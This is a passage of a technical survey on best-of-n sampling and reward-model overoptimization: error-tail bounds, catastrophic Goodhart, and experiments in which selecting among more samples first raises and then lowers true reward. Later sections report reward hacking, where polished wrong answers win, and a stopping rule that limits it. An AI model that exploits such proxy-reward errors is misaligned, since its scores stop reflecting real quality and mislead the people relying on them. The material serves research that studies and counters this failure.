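for every λ between 0 and 1/c. The exponential error satisfies this with σ = c = 1. Mroueh states the resulting limit for rewards. For errors, the derivation of σ√(2·KL) carries over with λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) in place of λ²σ²/2. The best choice of λ is now √(2·KL)/(σ + c√(2·KL)), which gives

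new average error ≤ σ√(2·KL) + c·KL.

The first term is the Gaussian limit, and the second accounts for the heavier tail. For exponential errors, the limit is 3.75σ at n = 16 and 9.35σ at n = 1,000, which is 58% and 44% above the actual average error of best-of-n. Knowing the exact error distribution lowers the limit only a little at n = 16, to 3.29σ. This is the highest average error that any policy with a divergence of 1.84 nats can reach, and best-of-16 falls well short of it.

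### Beyond exponential tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study errors whose chance of exceeding t is at most 2·e^(−(t/K)^θ). θ = 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails, θ = 1 gives exponential tails, and smaller values give heavier ones. For θ below 1, they prove that the largest of n errors is on average at most a constant times (log n)^(1/θ), even if the errors are correlated. The exponent can't be improved, but the constant makes the bound loose. For example, the square of an exponential variable with mean 1 has θ = 1/2. With sixteen such errors, the bound on the average of the largest is about 34, while the true average is 13.

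Power laws are heavier still. If the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−α), the largest of n errors grows like

n^(1/α).

If an error exceeds x with probability x^(−α), the largest of n errors is typically near the value where x^(−α) = 1/n, which is x = n^(1/α). With α = 3, eight times as many draws double this typical maximum, whereas for normal errors an eightfold increase from 125 to 1,000 draws adds well under one standard deviation. The variance of the heavy-tailed errors is finite only if α is above 2.

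The following table compares the winner's average error for equally good outputs with independent errors, in units of the standard deviation.

| Error | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Laplace | 1.90 | 4.80 |
| Exponential | 2.38 | 6.49 |
| Square of an exponential | 2.46 | 12.45 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 2.24 | 13.91 |
| √(2 log n) | 2.35 | 3.72 |

A Laplace error has exponential tails on both sides of zero. The power law here is a Pareto distribution, which has no values below 1 before centring.

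At n = 16 the five distributions are hard to tell apart, and the power law even stays below √(2 log n). Much of the power law's standard deviation comes from values so rare that sixteen draws usually miss them. The distributions differ greatly only when n is large enough for the draws to include such values, so a reward model with small errors at n = 16 may still have a tail that causes large errors at larger n.

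### A limit from the variance alone

If we know only the error's standard deviation σ, the KL divergence no longer gives a limit, but the *chi-squared divergence* does. This is the base-policy average of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is an output's new probability divided by its old one. Squaring gives much more weight to outputs that have become many times as likely.

For best-of-n with continuous scores, the ratio at quantile u is n·u^(n−1). Its square averages n²/(2n−1), and subtracting 1 gives

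χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

Mroueh shows that this, like KL_n, is an upper limit when outputs repeat or scores tie. The limit on the error then takes three steps:

1. The winner's average error is the base-policy average of ratio × error.
2. The error averages zero under the base policy, so replacing the ratio by (ratio − 1) changes nothing.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The two average squares here are χ² and σ².

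Therefore

average error of the winner ≤ σ(n−1)/√(2n−1).

This limit is 2.69σ at n = 16 and 22.3σ at n = 1,000. For large n it grows like σ√(n/2), so four times as many samples double it. Like the divergence limit, it holds however the true rewards vary, even if the error depends on them. For two or three samples it is smaller than the divergence limit.

For each n, a different error distribution reaches the limit exactly. Equality in step 3 requires the error to be proportional to n·u^(n−1) − 1. With n = 16, the reward model then underrates most outputs by about 0.37σ and overrates a few by up to 5.57σ. This error is bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian, but its sub-Gaussian parameter is well above its standard deviation. A single power law with α slightly above 2 gives nearly the same rate of growth, since n^(1/α) is then close to √n.

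*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the same inequality in a bound on regret. One term of the bound is the root-mean-square error multiplied by the factor √(1 + χ²). For best-of-16 the factor is 2.87, slightly more than 2.69 because the paper doesn't centre the error. The paper also concludes that light tails favour best-of-n and heavy tails favour more cautious selection, but it uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, and the tail is heavy if many outputs score close to the maximum.

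### What happens to true reward

A growing error does no harm if the true reward grows too. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out when a growing error does harm, assuming that true rewards lie within a fixed range and that the error is independent of them.

Suppose that a correct answer has true reward 1, a wrong one has 0, and some answer scores 5. Either it is correct with an error of 4, or it is wrong with an error of 5. By Bayes' rule, the score multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the ratio of the two errors' probability densities:

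| Error | Ratio at a score of 5 | Ratio at a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 90 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Laplace, σ = 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Power law, density proportional to x^(−4) | 2.4 | 1.08 |

To reach the same score, a wrong answer needs one more point of error than a correct one. Under normal noise, that extra point is so improbable at extreme scores that an answer with such a score is almost certainly correct. Under a power law, an error of 50 is hardly less likely than one of 49, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of correctness. The winner's score rises without limit as n grows, so the winner's true reward at large n depends on how much more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get an extreme score.

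The general theorem uses the slope of −log(density) far out in the error's upper tail. If this slope approaches a limit λ*, the winner's average true reward approaches

average of R·e^(λ*R) / average of e^(λ*R),

where R is the true reward of a base-policy sample. There are three cases:

- For normal errors the slope grows without bound, and true reward approaches the highest value in its range.
- For Laplace errors the slope is constant, and true reward levels off at a plateau between the base average and the maximum. With σ = 1, a model that is right half the time never exceeds 80%, and one that is right 10% of the time never exceeds 31%.
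- For power laws the slope falls to zero, and true reward returns to the base average. The same happens with log-normal errors and with all of Zhang and colleagues' examples that decay like e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1.

In the last case, if any finite n improves on a random pick, some finite n is best and samples beyond it are harmful. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n for answers that are correct half the time, using noise from Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, whose tail is a power law with α = ν. The best n is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the noise barely changes the best n. The scale mainly determines the size of the gain there.

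True reward approaches its limit at very different speeds in the three cases. With Laplace errors, it approaches its plateau geometrically fast. Under a power law with ν = 3, the remaining gain over the base average eventually shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples. Convergence is slowest with normal errors. If true rewards are uniform over their range, the shortfall from the maximum is eventually about σ/√(2 log n), and halving it requires raising n to the fourth power.

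True reward never falls as n grows if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. If the logarithm is not concave, a higher score can mean a lower chance of the better value for at least one two-valued true reward.

An experiment that stops at a finite n cannot rule out a later decline in true reward, because heavy-tailed errors may be too rare to have a visible effect by then. If a tiny share η of outputs receives power-law errors and the rest receive normal ones, the average true reward still returns to the base average as n grows. But sixteen samples contain an affected output with probability at most 16η. With η = 1/10,000, the average true reward at n = 16 therefore differs from the purely normal case by at most 0.16% of its range.

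### Synthetic tests of the three cases

Gui and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data. In their main tests, they drew true rewards uniformly between −1.73 and 1.73 (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and added nine kinds of error. They scaled the noise to give six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95, and selected from up to 512 candidates. For each of the 54 combinations, they simulated 20,000 candidate sets. They counted a decline only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 lay above zero.

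True reward never declined with normal or Laplace errors, and in most of the Laplace cases it levelled off. With Student's t errors, it declined at all six correlations for ν = 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, while ν = 10 was borderline. At ν = 30 it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually come back down. The factor n^(−1/ν), which governs that fall, is still 0.81 at n = 512, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5.

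With a higher correlation, the decline began at a larger n and was smaller. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop after it from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. For ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02, so a reward model of that kind would look safe in most practical tests.

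Two further sets, one with two-valued true rewards and one with normally distributed true rewards, brought the total to 162 combinations. The theorem doesn't cover normal true rewards because they have no maximum, so an extreme score can come from an extreme true reward as well as from a large error. Declines were rarer with normal rewards, occurring in 17 of 54 combinations, compared with 24 in the main set and 28 with two-valued rewards.

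### When bad answers have noisier scores

All of this assumes that the error is independent of quality. If it isn't, even normal errors can ruin the selection. The simplest case has two groups of answers with normally distributed scores: correct ones with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong ones with μw and σw. Yano and colleagues model best-of-n as a comparison between the highest score in each group. Means matter most at small n. At large n, the selected answer comes from the group with the wider spread, because its maximum grows faster.

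If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones have the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the approximate maxima equal, μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n), gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

A mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4 give n* = e^3.125 ≈ 23. n* is extremely sensitive to the spread gap. Reducing the spread gap to 0.2 raises n* to about 268,000, and increasing it to 0.6 lowers n* to 4.

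Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale and not the exact optimum, although it agreed well with the best n in their simulations. The formula ignores the share of correct answers, and it relies on √(2 log n), which is too high for a normal maximum at small n. For σc = 1, σw = 1.4, a mean gap of 1 and equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, numerical integration gives these accuracies:

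| n | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 23 | 65% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 38% |

The true peak is at n = 7. Increasing n to 23 loses little, but at 1,000 samples best-of-n does worse than a single draw.

Accuracy can also do the opposite, falling at first and then climbing towards 100% as n grows, if correct answers have the lower mean reward but the wider spread. If the spreads are equal, the selected answer eventually comes from the group with the higher mean.

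Gui and colleagues prove a version for true rewards that vary continuously. If the error is normal and its standard deviation σ is largest at a single true reward r*, the selected answer's true reward approaches r* as n grows. For an answer with true reward r, the log-density of a very high score s is roughly −s²/(2σ(r)²), and r otherwise affects only smaller terms. Best-of-n therefore converges on the worst answers if their scores are the noisiest.

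One simulation used the same uniform true rewards and an error spread that shrank as quality rose. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, true reward peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 respectively, then fell by between 0.6 and 1.94 points. The largest drop exceeds the distance from the average to the maximum, so in that case the selected answers were worse than random ones. At a correlation of 0.8, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. When the error spread instead grew with quality, true reward was highest at n = 512 in all six tests.

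*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives another counterexample. True rewards are standard normal, and only answers with true rewards between −1 and 1 receive an error, which is normal with standard deviation 2. The error has light tails and averages zero whatever the true reward. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from these mediocre answers, mostly those with true rewards close to 1. The average true reward therefore approaches 1 as the score increases, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0 rather than 1.

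### Penalties on KL divergence, and why best-of-n differs

The main result of Kwa and colleagues concerns reinforcement learning, where developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. They call an error heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. For such errors, they prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily large average error while its divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

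The construction moves a small probability c/t onto outputs whose error exceeds t. Those outputs raise the average error by at least about c. The cost in divergence is roughly

(c/t)·log((c/t) / P(error > t)).

Because the tail is heavy, −log P(error > t) grows more slowly than t, and the cost vanishes as t increases.

For the Pareto distribution with α = 3 from the table, the base probability of an error of at least t = 10,000 is 10^(−12). A policy that draws one in a thousand outputs from those with errors this large, and otherwise copies the base policy, has an average error of about 17σ. Its divergence from the base policy is only 0.02 nats. If the errors were sub-Gaussian, the average error at that divergence could be at most 0.2σ.

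If true reward has light tails, it also stays at the base average as the divergence vanishes. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of enormous proxy reward and no real improvement *catastrophic Goodhart*. They don't claim that training would find such a policy, since it is only one of many that score well. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without bound when error and true reward are independent, both have light tails, and true reward has no upper limit.

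Best-of-n cannot carry out this construction, which makes some outputs a billion times as likely as under the base policy. Best-of-16 can make an output at most sixteen times as likely. This cap also gives a crude limit on the winner's average error, which is at most n times the base-policy average of the error's positive part. The limit does not require the variance to be finite, so the winner's average error is finite for every n even when the error follows a power law with α between 1 and 2, which has infinite variance.

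The chi-squared divergence reflects the difference that KL misses. It is about a million for the policy in the example and 7.3 for best-of-16. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose replacing the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with one based on Rényi divergence, whose order-2 version is log(1 + χ²). For tails of the form e^(−t^θ), they prove that this penalty keeps the average reward finite and that best-of-n rewards grow no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ).

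The cap limits the size of the error but doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a similar method, which accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted outputs approaches the base average as the threshold rises. So best-of-n with a large n can also lose its gain in average true reward, as in catastrophic Goodhart, though the error at each n is finite.

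A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so the fixed errors of a reward model are bounded and none of these tails continues forever. In practice, the tail's shape matters only over the range that n draws can reach. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed in that range, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't show whether those errors are independent of quality.

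## What experiments with language models measured

If errors are normal and independent of quality, true reward can only rise as n grows. If true rewards are also normal, it rises in proportion to M_n. Four studies have tested these predictions by measuring true reward against n on real model outputs. Each computed the whole curve from a single batch of samples per prompt.

### A whole curve from one pool of outputs

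The direct way to measure best-of-64 is to draw 64 outputs, keep the highest scorer and look up its true reward. This gives only one measurement, and measuring best-of-32 requires new draws. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used samples more efficiently by drawing one pool of N outputs per prompt and averaging the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of n outputs. Any n outputs from the pool are independent samples from the base policy, so each subset is equivalent to a direct run of best-of-n and the average is unbiased.

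A short calculation replaces the list of subsets:

1. Sort the pool by proxy reward, from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank N).
2. The output at rank i wins a subset if the subset contains it and takes its other n−1 members from the i−1 outputs below it. This is true of C(i−1, n−1) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
3. There are C(N, n) subsets in all. The estimate is therefore the sum, over ranks i from n to N, of

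(true reward at rank i) × C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

The four answers with coin-flip errors in the first section can serve as a small pool. From lowest to highest score, they are C, A, D and B, with true rewards of 5, 6, 4.5 and 5.5. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives an estimated true reward of 5.25. The estimates for n = 1 to 4 are 5.25, 5.25, 5.25 and 5.5. Over all possible coin flips, the estimate for n = 4 would average 5.66, so a single prompt gives only a rough curve, and experiments average over many prompts.

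The method still needs a true reward for every output in the pool. As a substitute, Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected the second model to overestimate the true reward at large n, where the selection would start to favor outputs that this model also overrates.

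The highest-scoring output in the pool has weight n/N, so it accounts for a quarter of the estimate for its prompt at n = N/4 and all of it at n = N. For n above N there are no subsets to average, and extrapolating the curve is unsafe because errors too rare to matter in a pool of this size can still determine the result at larger n. Gui and colleagues prove this in general: for any measured curve, there is another that matches it arbitrarily closely up to the pool's size and later loses its entire gain.

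Within its range, a pool of outputs also shows where a decline in true reward comes from. Gui and colleagues average the true reward at each rank over all prompts and prove that the curve of true reward against n never has more turning points than the curve of these averages against rank. An extra draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, so the effect of going from n to n+1 depends mostly on how true reward changes near the quantile n/(n+1).

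### True reward that rises and then falls

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring such curves precisely, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, then used the proxies to select among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter model. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the individual numbers are now of historical interest, but the design is still in use.

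For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed

d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

with the divergence calculated as KL_n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d. Since doubling d quadruples the divergence, the fall takes far more samples than the rise. A curve that peaks at n = 100 would lose its whole gain only at about 5 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, as a test of its predictions, and the formula held up.

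The Gaussian calculation predicts the αd term, because M_n is nearly proportional to d. The ratio M_n/d is 1.29 at n = 4, 1.30 at n = 16 and 1.33 at n = 1,000, so the predicted line bends slightly upwards. The calculation does not predict the −βd² term.

A different distribution of true rewards can't explain the fall either, because with independent normal errors a higher score never means a lower expected true reward. Correlation between the error and the true reward can't explain it if the two are jointly normal. The gain on each prompt is then still a positive or negative constant times M_n, and so is the average over prompts, which therefore can't change direction as n grows.

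Gao and colleagues attribute the βd² term mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy scores such answers less accurately. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In line with this, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew larger. The gap between proxy and true reward, which is the selected answer's average error when both rewards are centred on the base policy, barely changed when a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead.

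Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same proxies. With reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed d(α − β·log d), and both the rise and the fall took much more KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change its wording in ways that increase divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. The limit σ√(2·KL) on the average error is valid for both methods, but the actual error can differ greatly at the same divergence.

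One weakness of the design is that the standard and the proxies are reward models of the same family. Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models might keep the results from applying to human judges.

### How much gain the training data can support

More training comparisons gave better results in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. But they found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a large universe of responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, and each prompt makes a random part of that universe admissible as answers. Their limit is

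gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The symbols mean the following:

- σ is the standard deviation of the *true reward*, written τ in earlier sections. It is not the spread of the error.
- K is the permitted KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over prompts. For best-of-n it can be set to KL_n.
- M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data.
- p is the probability that a given response is an admissible answer to a given prompt.

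The part with K is the sub-Gaussian inequality from the section on the Gaussian maximum, applied to the true reward. The part with M takes three steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible answers to a new prompt.
2. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The gain is therefore at most the expected maximum of zero and the centred true rewards of the admissible responses in the data. The proof of the √(2 log n) limit then applies, with 1 + 2pM in place of n.

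This limit applies to every training method, because the proof assumes nothing about how the proxy uses the comparisons. It holds for error-free labels and for noisy ones that follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response wins more often the larger its advantage. Aouad and colleagues also construct data sets and proxies that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. For best-of-n, the limit stops rising once KL_n exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which happens at roughly 5.4·pM samples. The limit therefore explains why true reward might level off, but it doesn't predict a fall.

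Their experiment repeats the 2022 design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, calculated the curve from these pools, and recorded its highest point for each M.

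If data are the bottleneck, this peak should grow like √(log M). For the smallest proxy trained on error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a line in √M and 0.571 for a line in M. Across all proxies trained on error-free labels, the √(log M) fit had an R² between 0.970 and 0.992. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones, it was between 0.947 and 0.963. Replacing best-of-n with a policy tilted towards high proxy rewards made little difference.

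These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fits about as well, with an R² of 0.990 for error-free labels and slightly better values than √(log M) for noisy ones. The two functions are almost indistinguishable over the tested range, where a linear fit of one to the other has an R² of about 0.998. Aouad and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for √(log M) only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

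Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. There is also no measured value for p, which they call a stylized measure of how well data from one prompt carry over to another. Without that value, the experiment can test the shape of the curve but not the height of the limit.

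The model's assumption that true rewards are normally distributed is also only an approximation. For four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions of true reward all had a longer left tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The distribution for the creative-writing prompt was the most skewed and also had heavier tails than a normal distribution. The study still supports slow, square-root-like growth of the achievable gain, but it doesn't test the distribution of the errors. Proxies of the same size selected better after training on more data, so σ, the spread of the error in the Gaussian calculation, can't be treated as a fixed property of a reward model's architecture.

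### Rare declines on problems with checkable answers

A program can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so correctness can be measured without a reward model. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school word problems (GSM8K). Four reward models each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. This gave sixteen curves of accuracy against n. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to n = 256 was statistically clear.

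Only one of the sixteen curves declined by this standard. It came from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model scoring MATH-500 answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256 (95% interval: 3.2 to 8.8 points). When the same model scored answers with the question included, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and then fell by 0.5 points, which was not a statistically clear decline.

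The answers and their correctness were identical in both conditions, so the decline comes entirely from the scores. Without the question, the reward model ranked 58% of pairs correctly, but the 1% of answers it scored highest were right 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. With the question, its top 1% were right 5.4 points more often than average. An independent error with a smoothly falling upper tail, however heavy, could reduce the top answers' accuracy to the average but not below it. The error must therefore have depended on whether the answer was correct, which violates the independence assumption as well as normality.

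When Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, the clear decline disappeared, so the missing question does not fully explain it. In the condition with the decline, the answer took the place of the user's message, and this unfamiliar format probably made the reward model's scores less reliable. The top-scoring answers in that condition were also less likely to have a final answer in the box that the checker reads, so some correct answers may have been counted as wrong.

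Gui and colleagues also analysed public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering thirteen trained reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six involved MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
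| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Four of these models rank wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, so best-of-n reduces the chance of selecting a correct program from the second sample on. Two normal distributions of equal width, with the higher mean for wrong programs, would produce the same steady fall, so an unusual tail isn't needed to explain it. For most of the models in the table, a higher score doesn't indicate a better answer, and only Eurus shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall.

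The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished; they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often defined the requested function and included explanatory text. Results also depended on which model wrote the code. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the eighth that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points more accurate than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, it was 12.7 points less accurate.

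To handle the bad cases, Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to detect a bad tail and choose a smaller n, then tested the choice on the other half. For the six combinations in the table, this scored 9.2 points higher on average than always using n = 32, and soft best-of-n gained the same amount. Pairwise ranking accuracy predicted the need for a smaller n almost as well as the accuracy of the top scorers did.

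For the other 59 combinations, and for fifteen of the sixteen curves on mathematics, the data are compatible with the Gaussian prediction that accuracy doesn't fall. They don't establish that the errors are Gaussian, since other distributions make the same prediction up to n = 32, where the public data end.

### Wrong answers with more widely spread scores

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers. Since the true reward is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, scores within the correct group or within the wrong group differ only because of errors. The spread of scores in each group therefore directly measures σ for that group.

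The Gaussian calculation assumes the same σ for correct and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues list the score spreads for three combinations of task and model, each with six reward models, which gives eighteen cases. Correct answers had the higher average score in all eighteen, but wrong answers had the wider spread in sixteen. Both exceptions came from the same 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. On 71% of individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the wider spread. If the errors are normal, accuracy on such problems first rises as n grows and eventually falls towards zero.

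Yet average accuracy kept rising. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3, it went from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. One reason may be that the pool contains too few samples to reach the turning point on hard problems. Applied to the published averages for this reward model and answers by Llama 3 8B, the crossover formula from the previous section puts that point at roughly 120 samples for GSM8K but at about 25,000 for the harder MATH problems. Extra samples also help on hard problems because the first few may include no correct answer.

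The shape of the distributions is probably another reason. In twelve of the eighteen cases, the scores of wrong answers had a shorter upper tail than lower tail, so some of their extra spread comes from very bad answers with very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. For the same Skywork model on MATH answers by Pythia 12B, the scores of wrong answers passed a test for a normal distribution on only 9% of problems and a test for a skewed normal distribution on 41%. For the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, they passed the test for a normal distribution on 45%.

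Yano and colleagues also report accuracy separately for cases where reward hacking occurred, meaning that accuracy fell at large n. For the Qwen3-based 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed near 16% up to n = 512, then dropped to 14% at n = 2,048 and 5% at n = 8,192. The last part of this drop might be smaller with a fresh pool of answers. A random subset of 8,192 of the 10,000 answers contains the pool's top scorer 82% of the time, compared with 20% for a subset of 2,048. At n = 8,192, a single wrong answer with the top score is therefore enough to make the selected answer wrong most of the time, and a group of problems chosen because their accuracy fell will contain many such answers.

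A stopping rule based on the Gaussian condition needs no correctness labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops sampling once the crossover formula predicts harm. With a planned budget of 8,192 samples, the rule cut sampling by 28% for the Qwen3-based 8-billion-parameter model and lowered overall accuracy only from 39.5% to 39.4%. In the cases with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, recovering only part of the loss.
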